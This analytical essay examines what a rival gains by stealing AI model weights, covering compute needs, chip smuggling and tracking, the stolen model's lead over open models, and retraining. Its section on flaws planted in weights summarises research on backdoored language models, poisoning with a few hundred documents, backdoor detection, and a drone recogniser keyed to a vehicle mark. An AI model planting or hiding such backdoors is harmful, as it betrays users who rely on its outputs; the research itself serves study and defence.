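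Training a leading model takes far more hardware. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train one, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. The Russian technology site Megaobzor reports in *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* that the 950DT has about half the H200's peak speed and 144 gigabytes of memory, which moves nearly 4 terabytes a second. On those figures, the 100,000 agents would need about 11,000 of these chips, so the 16,000 that Liang considered far too few for training could run all of them. If he meant the 950PR, a version with much slower memory, the thief would need at least twice as many chips or would have to accept slower agents.

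The contrast is weaker for ordinary models. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that Mistral trained its previous large model, which has 675 billion weights, on 3,000 H200s, probably fewer chips than 100,000 agents would need. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* cites an estimate by mainland Chinese media that training a model with 2 trillion weights takes about 30,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. Liang's figure is much higher, but he may have had a bigger model in mind, since DeepSeek plans one with 8 trillion weights. Training a model four times as large on proportionally more data would take sixteen times as much computing. Theft saves the most hardware when the model is at the frontier and the thief needs only a modest number of copies.

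### Where the chips would come from

China makes its own AI chips, but not enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

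Individual Huawei chips are closer to American ones than these totals suggest. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers put the older 910C at 60 per cent of the Nvidia H100's performance. The newer 950PR beats the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, but trails the H200, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* notes that one such system, with 384 processors, draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable machines. In September Huawei brought forward its next flagship chip to early 2027 and said each new generation would have roughly double the computing power of the last.

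Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. Poor software would hamper someone running a stolen model less, because running a finished model is simpler than training one, and DeepSeek has already adapted its V4 model to Huawei's hardware. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. By the arithmetic above, they could run about 1.5 million agents. A government that wanted 11,000 of these chips to run a stolen model could presumably take them.

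China's other source is smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of the method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of chips equal to about 282,000 H100s. If a share r of these really reached China, and investigators detect a share p of all smuggling, the true total is

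282,000 × r / p

With r at one half and p at one quarter, this gives 564,000. The total falls to 176,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggling and rises to 1.4 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI borrowed its central detection rate partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the rate is only an educated guess. A second estimate, based on the number of black-market dealers in China and how much they sell, was somewhat higher.

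Nvidia disagrees, and in a statement quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), it called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with the amount of computing power allegedly diverted, which equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, though most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

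The smuggling methods are fairly simple. American prosecutors accuse a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two associates of sending servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, that at least $510 million worth went on to China, and that the men set out bogus equipment for auditors to count. Even $510 million would buy some 16,000 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over a scheme involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, those machines could run about 20,000 of the agents described above.

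A rival can also get access to chips without moving them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to firms in South-East Asia. Rented chips seem a poor choice for running stolen weights, because the thief would have to load the weights onto someone else's computers and might be discovered.

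#### Tracking and disabling chips

Nvidia does not support diverted systems, which makes them harder to maintain but does not stop them working. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply that takes t seconds to come back shows that the chip is no farther away than

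d = 200,000 × t / 2 km

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. A chip in Shenzhen could not be passed off as being in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the lack of a reply is then a reason to send an inspector.

The industry's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that such requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, although they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Days later, congressional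 leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. The licences would work something like the replaceable keys of a code machine. However, an enemy could attack the licensing mechanism to disable American data centres, and the requirement would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips probably already in China.

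Those chips will matter less each year, even if they never break. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. If the total grows at the same rate as sales and smuggling stops, that share will fall to 1.2 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two. China would still have enough smuggled chips to run a great many copies of a stolen model.

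### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A model goes out of date much faster than a chip. The most useful comparison for a stolen model is the best open-weight models, because any rival can download them for free. Once an open model matches the stolen one, the stolen model gives a rival little further advantage.

Epoch AI found that open models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These two figures are not quite consistent, because Epoch AI's score for the best closed model rose from about 147 in April 2025 to about 159 a year later, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes eight months.

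The difference arises partly because models improve in jumps. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model in Epoch AI's data to pass that score, five months earlier, and it did so by nearly two points. Counting months from the first closed model to pass a score therefore makes open models look slightly closer than they are. The scores are also uncertain by several points.

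Other measurements support the longer estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills, the area where a spy agency could use a stolen model most immediately. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare their models for, and suggests that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some private testers run Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse, and this would exaggerate the gap.

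A model stolen on the day of its release would thus be better than the free alternatives for about four to eight months. If the thief took it three months after release and needed another month to get it running, little or none of that lead might remain. These estimates assume that open models continue to keep up. If American developers blocked distillation, or Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, a stolen model would stay ahead for longer.

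A stolen model keeps its abilities after it falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The targets for a stolen model with that skill change, though, as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws.

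#### Models worth more than their lead

Stealing a model before its release would give the thief a longer lead. If the developer spent three months testing and using the model internally, the lead of four to eight months would become seven to eleven. Other rivals could not yet distil the model, and the owners of the thief's targets would not yet have seen what it can do. Some developers hold models back because they are dangerous, so the unreleased ones may include those most useful for an attack.

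A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more again, because the rival can use it to build the next one. Suppose the stolen model does part of the research s times faster than people do, while a share r of the work cannot go any faster because it consists of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The whole of the research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r) / s)

If s is 5 and half the work is waiting, research goes 1.67 times as fast, and eight months of work produce more than thirteen months of progress. If 80 per cent is waiting, research goes only 1.19 times as fast, and the rival gains a month and a half of progress. The rival would still benefit after open models caught up, because by then it would have better models of its own.

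A chip shortage therefore protects the owner better here than it does against ordinary use of a stolen model. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on around eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. A Chinese developer with the same model could not have run it at anywhere near that scale. The owner also keeps using the model, so the theft would narrow the owner's lead but probably not put the thief ahead.

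### Whether retraining adds value

A rival could also try to improve a stolen model. Samuel White claims that a captured model's military value may grow exponentially through retraining. He bases this on the view that weights contain thousands or even millions of operational decisions in mathematical form, so capturing a model resembles acquiring an institution's experience.

Developers routinely retrain their own models. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier K2 model further, and K2.6 appears to continue the same line. On Epoch AI's index, the series rose from 145.6 points in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026. The frontier rose only slightly faster over the same months, so a skilled developer can keep an existing model from falling much further behind.

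The hardware for this is within a state's reach. Epoch AI puts the total training computation for K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the K2 version of the previous November. If an H200 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, the difference would occupy 1,000 of them for

1.6 × 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 4 million seconds ≈ 46 days

But Moonshot also has some of China's best engineers and, if the American accusations are right, a large supply of answers from Claude. A captor without these would gain less.

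Nothing in this evidence points to exponential growth. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI measured how much a model trained on ordinary text helps when someone retrains it to write computer code. They expressed the help as the amount of extra code the model would otherwise have needed to see. It grew with the amount of new training data D roughly as

D^0.18

Increasing the new data tenfold multiplied the value of the earlier training by only about 1.5. When new data was plentiful, small models pretrained on text sometimes did worse than models trained on code alone. A captured model therefore helps most when the captor has little data of its own, and helps less as the captor collects more.

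The advantage a captor gains also depends on which data it has. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the data an AI system has learned from distinguishes it from others, since the hardware and methods are mostly familiar. The paper says that networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is why commercial developers work with armed forces to retrain general models on military data. If so, the weights of a general model give a rival little specifically military ability, and the rival could start from an open model instead.

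Khlaaf and colleagues go further and call debates about publishing weights futile, because attackers can extract a model's parameters by querying it. This overstates what such attacks have achieved. Outsiders have recovered one layer of some commercial language models this way, but nobody has publicly recovered a whole model. Their argument about data is more convincing, and it also shows where White is most likely to be right. If a navy trained a model on decades of secret sonar recordings, a rival could not get that training from any open model, but the weights would give it much of the benefit without the recordings.

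The rival might even be able to move the skill into a different model. If the navy had started from a public model with weights w₀ and ended with w₁, the rival could download w₀ and calculate

w₁ − w₀

which is everything the secret training changed. Researchers showed in 2022 that adding such a difference to another model descended from the same w₀ often transfers the skill. This gives some technical support to White's suggestion that a captor could move a model's abilities into quite different weapons. It works only if both models come from the same original, and there is no known military case.

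White is therefore right that a model can gain value after capture, which a radar rarely does, but the added value comes from the captor's own chips, engineers and data.

### Flaws planted in the weights

An owner can't recall a stolen file but could make it dangerous to use. American intelligence reportedly did this with industrial technology in the Farewell affair of the early 1980s, after learning what Soviet agents were trying to obtain. The equivalent for a model is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

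Backdoors are fairly easy to plant. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might require more documents.

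A thief normally takes the same file the owner uses, so a developer that planted a flaw in it would expose its own customers to anyone who learned the trigger, including the insiders it was worried about. The developer could instead leave a flawed decoy on its network, but the thief would have to choose the decoy and be satisfied with it. If the real model were on public sale, the thief could test the decoy by asking both models the same questions and comparing the answers.

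A careful thief would also check the model for a backdoor. Anthropic's researchers found that a simple measurement of their backdoored models' internal activity showed almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave, although they cautioned that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect. However, cryptographers proved in 2022 that certain simple networks can carry backdoors that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. Their proof for full access does not cover large language models.

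The idea may be more practical for drones. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a road-sign recogniser to misread a stop sign whenever it had a small sticker. When they retrained a backdoored American recogniser for Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. An army could similarly train its targeting model to ignore vehicles with a certain mark. If an enemy captured the model and used it against the army, the army could paint the mark on its own vehicles. But the enemy might find the mark first by searching for an unusually small pattern that changes the model's output on nearly every picture. It could then use the mark to hide from every drone in the army's fleet.

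Even the suspicion of a backdoor has some value. If a rival spends two months testing a stolen model before connecting it to anything important, it uses up a quarter to a half of a four-to-eight-month lead. A rival that wants the model to find flaws in foreign software has less to fear, because it can test each attack on its own computers first.

### Models built into circuits

Some designers are trying to build model weights into fixed hardware. In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas presented a chip with a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The company claimed a speed of about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, far faster than ordinary chips, largely because the chip does not fetch the weights from separate memory. To make the model fit, Taalas quantised the weights heavily, which somewhat reduced the model's quality.

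Such a chip would have no model file to copy and no start-up software that a captor could exploit to extract one. The captor could still use the chip as it was, or query it. To get the weights, its engineers would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time and image them, as Soviet engineers did with Western processors, but with electron microscopes because the features are so much smaller. At three bits each, 8 billion weights come to 24 billion bits. Unlike an encryption key, which a single wrong bit makes useless, the model would give nearly the same answers with a few weights misread.

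Building the model into the chip would slow the owner's response to a capture. A drone with ordinary memory can receive a retrained model within hours, but one with a built-in model needs a new chip, which Taalas says takes about two months to produce. Until then, the rest of the fleet would have the same weaknesses as the captured drone. The Taalas chip has room for a small addition to the fixed weights, which an owner might use to correct some errors but probably not to change how the model processes images.

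The approach suits small models best. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take about 130 chips, which is practical in a data centre but not in a drone. A recogniser with 10 million weights would take up a tiny part of one chip. No weapon is publicly known to use such a chip, but its speed and low power consumption would be attractive in a cheap drone. The drone's designers might accept a fixed model if they expected to replace the whole aircraft within months.
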